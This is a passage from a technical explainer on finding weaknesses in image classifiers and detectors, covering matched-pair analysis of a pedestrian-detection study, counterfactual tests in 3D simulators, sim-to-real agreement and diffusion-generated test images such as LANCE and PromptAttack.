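The algorithm makes this split using only the recorded properties, not the scores. A score difference of almost 0.2 between the two parts therefore suggests that the cause is among those properties or closely tied to them. The tester can compare the parts property by property, choose one that differs a lot, and use it to define the next two slices. The study doesn't include this step, so it rules out one explanation for character 9's low scores but doesn't find the right one.

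An unmatched entry may still be ordinary. If two people stand in almost the same place, the algorithm may choose one of them every time and never the other. In a large slice, many unmatched entries will be ordinary ones like this. To find only the unusual ones, a tester can look for entries that have no counterpart within the cut-off.

### Applying the method to a classifier

A classifier is either right or wrong about an image, so *P* is 1 or 0 and each pair has a difference of 1, 0 or −1. Pairs where it is right both times or wrong both times add nothing to the sum. The matched difference is therefore the number of pairs where the classifier is right only about the first image, minus the number where it is right only about the second, all divided by the total number of pairs.

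In the earlier example, the classifier had an error rate of 30% on the 200 people in hats and 1.4% on everything else. Suppose 180 of those people have a close counterpart without a hat. The classifier gets only the hatless image right in 48 pairs, only the image with the hat right in 4, both right in 122 and both wrong in 6. The matched difference in error rate is (48 − 4)/180, or about 24 percentage points, compared with almost 29 without matching. Hats would then account for most of the gap. The hatless counterparts have an error rate of 10/180, or 5.6%, well above 1.4%, so the people in hats were also photographed in somewhat harder conditions.

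A score of 0 or 1 carries less information than an IoU because it does not distinguish a small mistake from a large one, so the tester will often need more pairs to measure a difference as precisely.

### When a matched difference shows a cause

Researchers have used matching since the 1940s to estimate the effects of treatments when they cannot run an experiment. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) reviews the conditions under which this works. In the pedestrian study, the "treatment" is being character 9, the outcome is the IoU, and the five matched properties correspond to patients' background characteristics. Statisticians call the distance cut-off a caliper, and *Asymptotics of Caliper Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2023) traces it to a 1973 paper by Cochran and Rubin.

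Inexact pairs are usually unavoidable. Stuart mentions a 1947 study with 671 people in one group and 523 in the other, but only 23 pairs that agreed exactly on six characteristics. She also advises researchers to form pairs without looking at the outcomes, so that nobody can choose pairs that give a desired result. The algorithm of Gannamaneni and colleagues follows this advice, although they chose which characters to compare based on the characters' scores on the same data. With hundreds of entries per character, chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 0.16 or more, but it could explain gaps of that size in small slices.

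The first condition for a causal reading is that no confounder goes unrecorded. If nobody recorded which camera took each dog photograph, the matched images of two breeds may still come from different cameras, and the tester would then attribute the camera's effect to the breed. Stuart recommends matching on a generous list of properties, because leaving out an important confounder usually does more harm than including an irrelevant property. An unrecorded property matters less if it is correlated with a recorded one. For example, pedestrians matched on distance will also tend to be similarly sharp.

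Simulated images have an advantage here because the simulator can record most of what it draws. Real photographs need labels, such as those CLIP supplied for Gannamaneni and colleagues' 2025 search for weak slices, and matching on wrong labels leaves part of the confounding in place. No test can prove that every confounding property has been recorded, but the tester can calculate how strongly an unrecorded property would have to be related to both the slice and the score to produce the whole matched difference. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis.

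The second condition is that the slices overlap enough. If every photograph of a breed came from one camera that took no other pictures, no pairing can separate the effect of the breed from that of the camera. The cut-off prevents bad comparisons by dropping entries without a close counterpart, but the result then applies only to the remaining entries. A report should therefore give the share of entries dropped. *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)* (2026), which presents a matching method for large studies, gives both the share of treated units with no possible match and the share kept in the final analysis, but the pedestrian study gives neither.

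Using the smaller slice as the reference also affects what the result means. The comparison of characters 4 and 9 covers the conditions in which character 9 appears, while the comparison of characters 8 and 9 covers those in which character 8 appears. This may be one reason the matched difference is larger for character 8.

Pairs within the cut-off may still differ in ways that matter. The bounding boxes in the pedestrian data go up to 100,000 pixels, so a box of 5,000 pixels and one of 1,000 differ by only about 0.04 on the rescaled axis, even though one person takes up five times as much of the picture. Stuart calls checking the matched groups perhaps the most important step. The usual check is to take the difference between the two groups' averages for each property and divide it by the property's standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.25 are too large. Gannamaneni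 and colleagues do not report such a check.

The number of properties also affects how much imbalance remains after matching. In *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?*, Jin (2026) analysed matching on *d* continuous properties with each match used only once. Jin proved that with up to three properties, under favourable conditions, the imbalance becomes negligible compared with ordinary sampling error as the data grow. With four it can be as large as the sampling error, and with more than four it can exceed it by an ever wider margin. This is because the imbalance can shrink as slowly as *n*^(−2/*d*), where *n* is the number of entries, while sampling error shrinks as *n*^(−1/2). With five properties, halving the imbalance could take 5.7 times as much data, compared with four times as much to halve the sampling error. Earlier work found the same rate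 for matching that reuses entries, as the pedestrian study does.

These results show what can go wrong, but the pedestrian data may be easier than the worst case. Distance and visibility largely determine pixel count and box size, so the five properties contain less independent information than five unrelated ones would.

The third condition is that the tester must not match on a consequence of the tested property. A drug that works by lowering blood pressure will look useless if we compare only patients with equal blood pressure after treatment. In the pedestrian study, pixel count and box size depend partly on the character. The children in CARLA are about half as tall as the adults, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance. In 2021, Gannamaneni and colleagues placed every character at the same spot. Character 12, a child, scored lower than character 26, an adult about equally common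 in the training images. They thought physical size was probably the main reason. Matching on pixel count would tend to remove this effect and hide the model's weakness on children.

The difficulty with the small breed of dog may also apply to character 9. The simulator placed the pedestrians at random on a set of pavement locations, so distance and visibility should differ between characters only by chance, but size differs by design. If character 9 is one of the six children, matching may have removed an effect of its small size, and more images of small pedestrians, including character 9, could be worth collecting after all. The loose matching on box size makes this explanation less likely, and chance differences in where the characters stood could also have produced the original gap. A tester could check by matching again without pixel count and box size. If the gap came back, size would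 probably be the cause.

### How firm the pedestrian results are

The most serious limitation for safety is that Gannamaneni and colleagues kept only pedestrians with an IoU above 0, which excludes every pedestrian the model missed completely. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 pedestrians of one character and 60 of 100 of another, with an average IoU of 0.6 for each character on those it finds. The two characters look equally easy to detect if the misses are excluded, but their averages are 0.54 and 0.36 if each miss counts as 0. Character 9 could in principle have this kind of problem, and matching the remaining entries would not reveal it. The mistake would be obvious in a test of a classifier, because dropping every image with a score of 0 would leave an accuracy of 100%.

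The researchers also excluded pedestrians more than 100 metres away, because they considered detection at that distance a matter of chance, and pedestrians with bounding boxes above 100,000 pixels, which they treated as rare outliers. The second group may be small, but these pedestrians appear largest in the image, typically because they are very close to the car.

A further limit is the wide spread in scores that remains after matching. The researchers estimated how large an effect the known properties might have by imagining two equally common groups of pedestrians with the same spread and different averages. If *σ*₀ is the standard deviation of the differences between random pairs and *σ*₅ is the one after matching on five properties, the two averages lie

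√(2(*σ*₀² − *σ*₅²))

apart. They put this at about 0.2. Since *σ*₀ was about 0.35, *σ*₅ must still have been around 0.3, so two pedestrians who are alike on all five properties often get very different scores. Some of this is measurement error. Gannamaneni and colleagues calculated each IoU inside a rectangle cut out around the pedestrian, and they note that the result can be wrong when two people overlap there. The rest presumably comes from things the five properties leave out, such as the direction a person is facing.

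A large spread is tolerable if there are enough pairs, but the 2023 study reports neither the number of pairs nor any confidence intervals. The 26 characters have an average of about 940 entries each, so a rough calculation might assume 900 independent pairs. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would then be about ±0.02.

However, the pairs are not independent, because the algorithm reuses entries. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often. Character 4's overall average must lie between 0.412, the average of its matched entries, and 0.599, the average of the rest. It must also be 0.163 above character 9's average, which is at least 0.391, so no more than about 24% of character 4's entries were used as matches. Since characters 4 and 9 have similar numbers of entries, each matched entry was matched to at least about four pedestrians on average. This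 reuse would widen the interval to roughly ±0.03. The interval is probably wider still, because the simulated car records pictures as it drives and the same pedestrian is likely to appear in several of them.

Character 23's matched deficits of 0.22 to 0.24 are far outside any such interval. For character 9, the differences of 0.009, 0.023 and −0.027 are compatible with zero, but 0.051 may not be. These results support the researchers' main contrast between the two characters, but they don't show that character 9 has no weakness.

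Anyone repeating the study should calculate the intervals with a method designed for reused matches. Meng, Smith and Miratrix (2025), in *Variance estimation after matching or re-weighting*, tested a leading method that resamples the data. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 61% of the time when the matching reused many entries. The formula they analyse kept coverage at about 95% in the same simulations. This formula corrects only for the variance, so a tester who matches on many properties also has to deal with the remaining imbalance, for example by adjusting the scores with a regression after matching.

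Finally, the scored images appear to be the network's own training images. Gannamaneni and colleagues split the 10,099 images in the 2021 dataset into 7,394 for training, 1,303 for choosing settings and 1,402 for testing. In the 2023 study they used exactly 7,394 images, and they write that they trained the network on these and chose the characters by average performance on "the entire training data". A network can do well on its training images and still fail on similar new ones, so character 9 might have a weakness that these scores do not show. The 1,402 test images could not easily settle this, because in the 2021 study some characters scored better on them than on the training images, possibly because each character had so few test entries. A larger set of new images from the same simulator would be a better check on both characters.

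## Changing one property at a time in a simulator

Matching depends on finding two images that happen to be alike. With a simulator, a tester can instead create the pair by rendering a scene, changing one setting and rendering it again. This gives tighter control than any other source of comparison images, but the model is tested only on simulated images and may respond differently to photographs.

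### How a renderer isolates a property

A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene's objects, lights and camera, each with its own settings. An object's settings include its mesh (a surface made of small polygons), material, position and size. To show a mug from behind, the tester turns it by 180° and leaves the lamp, the table and everything else unchanged, so there is no hidden difference like the camera in the photographs of dog breeds. The tester also knows the correct label, which stays the same as long as enough of the mug is visible.

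One setting can still change several things in the picture. If the camera moves around the mug, the new picture shows another side of it, different light on that side and a different part of the room.

A badly built simulator may also make two properties change together. Sarkar (2026) built one deliberately in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*. Its "rough" drawing style made shapes 30% larger, and its "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller. Sarkar measured each property's influence on a model's errors with an F-statistic, which is higher for a stronger influence. The F-statistic for style was 2.4 with a clean simulator and 7.1 with the flawed one, while the F-statistic for size was 11.4 with the clean simulator and 3.6 with the flawed one. A tester who trusted the flawed simulator would have attributed an effect of size to style.

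### Counterfactual simulation testing

Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues introduced the name "counterfactual simulation testing" in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (November 2022). They rendered 272,000 images of everyday objects on a table in a simulated kitchen, using 92 object models and 27 lighting environments. The objects are split very unevenly across 17 classes, with 15 pillows but only one microwave.

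Their main measure is the proportion of correct predictions that a network conserves. The tester picks a reference condition, normally an easy one, and then changes the property to a new value *θ*:

conserved(*θ*) = (number right in the reference condition and still right at *θ*) / (number right in the reference condition)

Suppose a network recognises 80 of 100 objects in the reference pose. After a rotation of 60°, it still recognises 52 of those 80, so it has conserved 52/80, or 65%.

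The measure ignores the 20 objects that the network got wrong before the rotation. If the rotation corrects 4 of them, plain accuracy falls from 80% to 56%, but the conserved proportion is still 65%. Ruiz and colleagues saw similar corrections in the network ConvNeXt, which sometimes recognised an object only after they had placed another object partly in front of it. A tester who wants the net effect of a property should therefore count changes in both directions, as with matched pairs.

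Ruiz and colleagues counted a prediction as right if the correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring ones (top-5). The networks often put "dining table" first, which is a reasonable answer for an object on a table.

### ConvNeXt and Swin

Ruiz and colleagues compared two families of network. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels through small filters, layer by layer. A transformer divides the image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others. Earlier comparisons had mostly used older convolutional networks, so the team chose ConvNeXt, which has a more modern design, and the transformer Swin. They tested five pairs, and the two networks in each pair had nearly the same size and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

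| Property | Values | Which network conserved more |
|---|---|---|
| Object rotation | Full turn in 15° steps | ConvNeXt on average, by a small margin |
| Camera position around the object | Full circle in 30° steps | ConvNeXt, by a larger margin |
| Object size | 100% down to 20% | ConvNeXt clearly in three pairs, nearly equal in two |
| Camera elevation | 0° to 90° in 5° steps | ConvNeXt from above, mixed at lower angles |
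| Occlusion | Another object passes in front | Swin slightly, more so when occlusion is severe |

All ten networks lost many correct answers. The best, the largest ConvNeXt, kept about 73% of its correct answers when the camera moved from 45° elevation to directly overhead. Larger networks and those with more varied training data generally did better.

ConvNeXt's lead was larger when the camera moved than when the object turned. Ruiz and colleagues attribute part of this difference to lighting, but moving the camera also changes the background. A cleaner test could use their 27 lighting environments to change only the light while keeping the camera and object fixed.

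They also checked the occlusion result on real photographs by blanking out random patches of ImageNet images. Swin was slightly ahead when less than half of the image was missing and far ahead when more was missing. However, the supplement describes a newer version, Swin V2, as nearly identical to Swin under occlusion but also as less robust than ConvNeXt. Together, these statements are hard to reconcile with the main result, so the occlusion finding is less certain than the others.

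### The gap between simulated and real images

The smallest ConvNeXt, ConvNeXt-T, scores 82.1% on ImageNet and 24.7% on the simulated images. Only part of this drop comes from the rendering. The simulated set has many deliberately difficult views, and predictions of "dining table" count as errors in the 24.7% figure. Top-5 accuracy on the same images is 46.7%. With the objects at full size, the largest Swin and ConvNeXt reach top-5 accuracies of 90.5% and 93.8%.

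The problem is reduced further if the measure counts only objects that the network recognised in the reference condition. If a network cannot recognise a simulated hammer in any pose, its failure on the rotated hammer is not evidence about the effect of rotation, so the measure leaves that hammer out.

However, each network is then judged on a different set of objects. Suppose network A recognises 60 easy objects and 30 hard ones in the reference pose, while network B recognises only the 60 easy ones. After rotation, A still recognises 54 of the easy objects and 9 of the hard ones, which is 63 of its 90, or 70%. B still recognises 51 of its 60, or 85%. B looks more robust, although A did better on the objects that both had recognised (90% against 85%). Comparing networks only on images that both classify correctly in the reference condition avoids this problem.

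This is probably a minor problem for the largest pair in the size test. The two models' accuracies were 90.5% and 93.8%, so at least 84.3% of the full-size images were classified correctly by both. ConvNeXt also had the higher top-5 accuracy on the whole simulated set in all five pairs. The objects it classified correctly at first therefore probably included more hard ones that it could then get wrong, which makes its lead more convincing.

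The measure also can't correct for rendering flaws that matter only after the change. If a simulated frying pan looks right from the front but has unrealistic reflections from above, the network may classify it correctly from the front and wrongly from above because of the renderer. Ruiz and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training the networks further on the simulated objects in the reference pose. ConvNeXt still did better under rotation, except for some small versions whose accuracy collapsed when the object faced backwards.

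### 3DB and combinations of properties

The method was in use before it got its current name. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) presented 3DB, a general tool for such tests. The tester supplies meshes, backgrounds and a list of permitted changes, and 3DB renders the scenes, runs the model and records the results. Leclerc and colleagues tried it on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network with an ImageNet accuracy of 69.8%.

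One of their experiments tested a possible cause of a weak slice. The network did worse on a coffee mug when the inside was visible. The researchers noticed that mugs in the training photographs usually contain coffee, so they added a control that fills the simulated mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. From a fixed viewpoint, the prediction stayed the same for all the mixtures only 20.7% of the time. Coffee made "coffee mug" the most likely answer, while more water shifted the predictions towards "bucket" and more milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

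The network clearly responds to the liquid, but this mug was a poor starting point for measuring lost accuracy. The network recognised it only 13.4% of the time, even on a plain white background and in an easy pose, compared with 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. Lemons showed the opposite gap, as the network recognised the simulated lemon every time but only 76% of the photographed ones.

Changing one property at a time can miss failures that need two changes together. The same network usually recognised an orange at double size, but failed at that size against one sunlit mountain background. Testing every combination soon requires many tests, so Sarkar uses the statistical design of experiments to select a balanced subset, proposing 8 of the 32 combinations for five two-valued properties. Eight combinations are too few to separate the effect of each property from the joint effects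 of pairs of other properties, so such a small design is better for a first screening than for identifying a cause.

*MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) used far more images. It has 2,618 meshes from 560 ImageNet classes and a renderer with nine settings for the camera, light and background. The researchers first searched for values of these settings at which a network recognised each mesh, so that a bad mesh would not count as a weakness of the network. All but five of the meshes were recognised by at least one of three networks, and moving the camera closer made those five recognisable too.

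For meshes from 100 classes, they rendered 5,000 images each, varying all nine settings at once, and tested 20 networks. They then used regression to estimate how each setting affects the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences for every network.

ConvNeXt's pattern of sensitivities was closer to the transformers' than to that of older convolutional networks. The differences Ruiz and colleagues found are therefore better understood as differences between two designs than between convolutional networks and transformers in general. Galella and colleagues intend their collection for comparing sensitivities, not for measuring absolute robustness in deployment.

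### Rebuilding simulated scenes in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues also checked whether simulated failures occur with physical objects. They made a 3D model of a studio room and used 3DB to find ten scenes for each object, five that ResNet-18 got right and five that it got wrong. They then rebuilt each scene in the studio, using a phone app that overlaid the rendering on the camera view to help them align the object.

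In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both. If the two results had been unrelated, they would have agreed about 50% of the time, because half of the chosen renderings were failures. Results were more reliable for objects with simple, non-metallic materials, such as the bowl and the sandal, than for the hammer and the drill.

This is good evidence that many of the failures were not artefacts of the simulator, though it comes from one room and one network. The researchers had also adjusted the objects' textures by hand for realism, so a less careful simulation might do worse.

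### Agreement with real scenes since 2025

A counterfactual test needs the simulated change to have the same effect as the real one, even if overall accuracy differs. Suppose rain lowers a detector's accuracy from 95% to 80% on real roads and from 85% to 70% in the simulator. The simulated accuracy is 10 points too low in both conditions, but the 15-point loss from rain is correct. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) evaluates robot simulators similarly, by whether they preserve the ranking of control programs and the pattern of failures for each kind of change.

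How closely artificial tests match real-world results can vary greatly between properties. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares how models perform on real driving scenes in bad conditions and on photographs with artificial versions of those conditions. The artificial versions are made with image filters, not full simulations, but the problem is the same. The correlation across models was 0.759 overall, 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. A tester who relied on the overall figure would have trusted the artificial fog and brightness tests far too much.

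Results from robotics vary just as much. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success at picking up objects, based on 752 real trials, while *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58 on other tasks. These figures also depend on how well a robot handles objects, so they can't be applied to image classifiers. Developers of driving systems interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) considered perception particularly difficult to simulate because of lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour. A simulator good enough for testing route planning may therefore be unsuitable for testing a vision model.

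Even when a model gives the same output for a real scene and its simulated copy, it may rely on different parts of the image. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Quantifying Fidelity*, using 2,126 pairs of real and simulated driving images and three models that predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines, respectively. For each image, they estimated which regions would have to change to alter the output, and compared these regions within each pair. For the steering model, pairs with more similar outputs had only slightly more similar regions (a correlation of −0.21 between output agreement and the difference in regions). There was no clear relationship for the other two models.

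In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) found correlations even closer to zero on 60 further pairs, using synthetic images from ten generators. Their method detected a reliance they had planted as a check. But for two of the three models, the ranking of the generators depended on the technique for estimating the important regions, so some of the weak correlation may come from noisy estimates.

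The same experiments also show that how realistic a synthetic image looks is a poor guide to how closely its predictions match those for the real image. For the generator whose pictures most closely resembled their targets, the drivable areas predicted for the real and synthetic images had an average overlap of 0.38. The highest overlap, 0.58, came from a generator whose pictures the researchers classed as failures.

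Digital twins, detailed simulated copies of real places, make such comparisons easier. *DrivIng* (2026) provides one for an 18-kilometre route, with simulated vehicles at the positions recorded on the real road. The simulator substitutes the closest available vehicle model, so shapes and surfaces still differ. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) notes that both geometric errors and differences in appearance contribute to the gap between a detector's real and simulated results. A tester therefore needs to measure the geometric alignment separately before attributing the gap to rendering.

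Simulators can test scenes that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a car. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This removes failures caused by the quirks of one simulator, but all three may share a flaw, such as unrealistically clean roads. The rule can also discard a real weakness if only one simulator reproduces the condition well enough to trigger it.

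## Generating test images from edited text descriptions

A text-to-image generator can draw almost anything a tester can describe, such as schnauzers pulling a dog sled or an orange minivan in a snowy forest, whereas a simulator can show only objects that somebody has modelled in three dimensions. The tester has less control than with a simulator, though, because changing one word of the description may change many things in the picture.

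### How a diffusion model draws a picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. During training, a program mixes random noise into a picture in many small steps until only noise is left. After step *t*, the picture is

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ × *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) × *ε*

where *x*₀ is the original picture, *ε* is the noise and *a*ₜ falls from 1 towards 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and has to predict *ε*. Once trained, it can start from pure noise, predict the noise, remove a little of it and repeat until a clear picture remains.

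The text comes in through cross-attention, a calculation of how strongly each word should influence each part of the picture. Generators usually amplify its effect by making two predictions at every step, one with the description and one with an empty text, and exaggerating the difference:

prediction = *ε*(empty) + *w* × (*ε*(text) − *ε*(empty))

With *w* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the description. Prabhu and colleagues use 7.5 in their LANCE system.

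### Editing a photograph or generating a new one

A tester who wants to show a street in snow can edit a photograph of that street or generate a new picture of a snowy one. Editing gives more closely matched pairs, because most of the photograph stays the same. Generating new pictures gives a wider range of scenes, but the cars, buildings and light change too, so the tester has to compare groups of pictures instead of pairs.

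Editing was hard at first because even a small change to the text often produced a completely different picture, as Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*. They solved this by saving the cross-attention maps from the first picture and reusing them for the second, so that each word kept its place in the layout.

This works for images that the model generated itself. For a photograph, the tester must first find a noise pattern from which the model would generate that photograph, which is called inversion. *Noise Map Guidance* (2024) explains that good edits need a *w* well above 1, but the exaggerated predictions then lead away from the photograph. Null-text inversion corrects this by adjusting the numbers that represent the empty text, step by step, until the model's path leads back to the original.

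Newer image editors accept a plain instruction. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used one, Qwen-Image-3.0, to change a single object or attribute per photograph, and reports success in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts (86.6%), at a total cost of about 643 yuan.

### One change at a time with LANCE

LANCE, from May 2023, was an early system that automated the whole test. A captioning model first describes a photograph in at least 20 words. A language model then changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the kind of picture (for example, from a photo to a painting). Prabhu and colleagues trained this language model on about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5.

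A filter removes rewrites that are too close in meaning to the correct label, since they might change the right answer. It misses some indirect changes. When the label was "space bar", one rewrite turned a typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar.

LANCE next inverts the photograph and redraws it to fit the new caption, reusing the attention maps of the original. The share of drawing steps that reuse the original's layout matters a great deal. A change of weather needs a low share and a change of colour a higher one, so the system tries six values from 40% to 90%. To judge the results, it uses CLIP embeddings and calculates

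cos(image′ − image, caption′ − caption)

where the prime marks the edited version. The value is high if the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. LANCE discards edits that score too low, and finally runs the model under test on the originals and the remaining edits.

The test used 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on the surroundings. LANCE produced 781 edited images. The researchers also passed the photographs through the generator without an edit as a reconstruction control.

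| Model | Original accuracy | Reconstructed | Edited | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 74.01% | 5.8 |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 79.00% | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 81.18% | 4.2 |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 48.27% | 8.0 |

The generator alone changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the drops came from the edits or from the way the test counted them. The number of edits varied between classes, with many for swimming caps, for instance, and few for hockey pucks. If a class that is already difficult gets more edits than the others, accuracy on the edited set will fall even if no edit has any effect. Comparing each photograph only with its own edits would avoid this. The sets are also small. If we treat them as independent samples, each drop has a margin of error of about four or five points, so ConvNeXt's 4.2-point drop is borderline.

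LANCE is more convincing as a source of hypotheses. The researchers grouped similar word changes within a class and looked for groups that strongly affected the model's confidence in the correct label. They found that ResNet-50's confidence in "dog sled" depends on the breed of the dogs, which no one had listed as a property to test. The model recognised a sled pulled by huskies but not the edited version with schnauzers, and its confidence also fell for other breeds that commonly pull sleds.

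### Edits that keep an object's outline

A segmentation model needs a correct label for every pixel, so an edit that shifts the edge of a car makes the old labels wrong. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* that general editing methods often disturb an object's boundaries or surroundings, a fault they call "edits leakage".

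Their method uses the object's known outline, or mask, to prevent this. To turn a white bus red, for example, it steers the influence of the word "red" toward the area of the bus during generation. After each step, it replaces everything outside the bus with the corresponding part of the original image. To change an object's size or position, it cuts out the object, shrinks or moves it, updates the labels and uses a diffusion model to fill the gap.

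Yin and colleagues built two test sets this way, Pascal-EA and COCO-EA, and tested 13 segmentation models on them. The scores are average IoU, in percent.

| Images | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| Reconstructed, no edit | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| Colour changed | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| Material changed | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| Weather changed | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| Style changed | 76.2 | 35.6 |

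They conclude that models are more vulnerable to changes of material than to the other changes of appearance. This is true on Pascal-EA, where a new material lowers performance by 23 points compared with the reconstructed images, but on COCO-EA changes of weather and style lower it more than changes of material do. Changes of size and position have smaller effects, between about 2 and 3.5 points in the harder settings.

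The material result may also have more than one cause. Turning an object into wood can turn it brown, as the researchers acknowledge. Colour is unlikely to explain most of the drop on Pascal-EA, where changing colour alone lowers the score by less than 3 points. A more serious doubt is whether the original labels still apply after the edit, since the Pascal classes include animals and a horse made of stone is arguably a statue.

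The method also ignores pixels in the edited pictures where a reference model's loss (a measure of how wrong its prediction is) is more than twice the average for that class. This removes failed edits, but it can also hide real weaknesses that the reference model shares with the models under test. Yin and colleagues advise checking any findings against real data.

### Keeping only the outlines

Another approach keeps the outlines of a photograph and redraws everything else. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model changes details of the photograph's caption, such as the colour of a bird, and a diffusion model draws a new picture from the edited caption and the edges of the original. The bird keeps its place and shape, but its feathers and the twig beneath it are new.

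The test set contained 125,000 images generated from 25,000 ImageNet pictures. ResNet-18's error rate was 5.3% on the originals and 53.3% on the new images. This comparison is hard to interpret because ResNet-18 normally gets about 30% of ImageNet's test photographs wrong, which makes 5.3% an unusually low starting point, and because there was no reconstruction control to show the effect of redrawing alone.

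The checks of the labels are also inconsistent. People judged that 299 of 300 randomly chosen new images still showed the right object, but that only 82.7% of the images ResNet-18 had misclassified did. If 53% of all images are misclassified and 17% of those no longer show the right object, then at least 9% of all images no longer show it. A random sample of 300 should therefore have contained about 28 such images, but it contained only one. This inconsistency casts doubt on the estimate by Baresi and colleagues, which takes the 82.7% into account, that 38.9% of the new images, averaged over three networks, reveal real failures.

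### Searching rare combinations with PromptAttack

A test set may have no photographs of a rare combination to edit, so PromptAttack generates them from scratch. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, begin with an operational design domain written as a list of properties and values. The values go into a sentence template, so that one test might ask for a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. For each description, a diffusion model draws 16 pictures, and the classifier gives each of them a probability for the correct class. PromptAttack ranks the descriptions by the median of

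1 − *f*(correct class)

so that one or two badly drawn pictures do not decide the result.

For minivans, the list had 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, counting a neutral value for each property, which makes 18,720 descriptions. Generating 16 pictures for each would produce almost 300,000. Combinatorial testing reduces this by choosing descriptions so that every combination of values for any three properties appears at least once, which took only 1,230 descriptions. No selection could be much smaller, because colour, weather and background alone have 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 combinations. However, a weakness that depends on four or five exact values may go untested.

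To test the search, errors were planted in a CLIP-based classifier that tells cars from trucks. Each error made the classifier tend to call one kind of car a truck, such as a red van in a forest. The test covered 20 of the 100 possible combinations of colour, background and type. With 16 pictures per description, PromptAttack ranked the planted error at or very near the top. Surprisingly, it also worked well with crude pictures drawn in only five steps. Fidelity to the description mattered more than picture quality, and an older version of Stable Diffusion beat two newer ones, apparently because it followed the requested colours more closely. However, the planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones because they matched the search's own list of properties exactly.

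The search then found errors in ordinary ImageNet classifiers. ViT-B/16, a transformer, classified 300 of 1,000 images of small orange minivans, seen from behind in a snowy forest, as snowplows. Changing any one of these properties by itself did not mislead it. The model probably made this mistake because snowplows are often orange and often stand in snow, and a rear view doesn't show that the plow is missing. On the same description, the older network VGG16 made the mistake for 25% of the images and ConvNeXt-B for 1%. ConvNeXt-B's low error rate suggests that the images do show minivans.

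Metzen and colleagues also found 16 real photographs that fitted the description. The classifiers mistook between 6 and 8 of them for snowplows, and even ConvNeXt-B mistook 6. Sixteen photographs are too few to estimate an error rate, but 6 errors are far more than the 1% rate on the generated pictures would suggest. This may be because many of the generated "rear views" showed the minivan partly from the side, where the missing plow is easier to notice. The generated pictures therefore revealed a real weakness but were unreliable for estimating its size.

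In a second search, the researchers looked for a known and harmful error in which a classifier labels Black people as apes. When they considered only the "human" and "ape" scores, one network made this error on up to 25% of the pictures generated for some descriptions, such as elderly African men with long hair. The pictures for that description were quite similar, so the weakness may be narrower than the description suggests.

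Image generators have gaps in their own training, which are likely to affect the same rare combinations that a tester wants to see. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, 2025) reports that text-to-image models often get details such as the number and colour of objects wrong. The problem persists in newer generators. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) had to reject many generated images. This is consistent with a bias towards familiar attributes, although some were merely ambiguous or of poor quality.

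### Compounding edits in the Goldilocks method

PromptAttack searches a list of changes written in advance. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, November 2026) presents a method in which a language model invents each change, building on the last. The method's name refers to the middle ground between tiny changes to pixels and entirely different kinds of picture.

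For a classifier, the method starts from a sentence such as "a photo of a dragonfly". It takes only the label from the original photograph, so the new images are not edited versions of it. Each round then has four steps:

1. GPT-6 Luna, a language model, writes ten new captions. In the first round, each one adds another object or creature, changes the object's appearance or changes the setting.
2. A filter removes captions that read unnaturally.
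3. A diffusion model draws one picture per caption, and an object detector discards pictures in which it can't find the dragonfly.
4. A surrogate model, usually ResNet-50, classifies the rest. The caption whose picture gave it the highest loss becomes the starting point for the next round.

The filter in the second step uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *n* words of a caption the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

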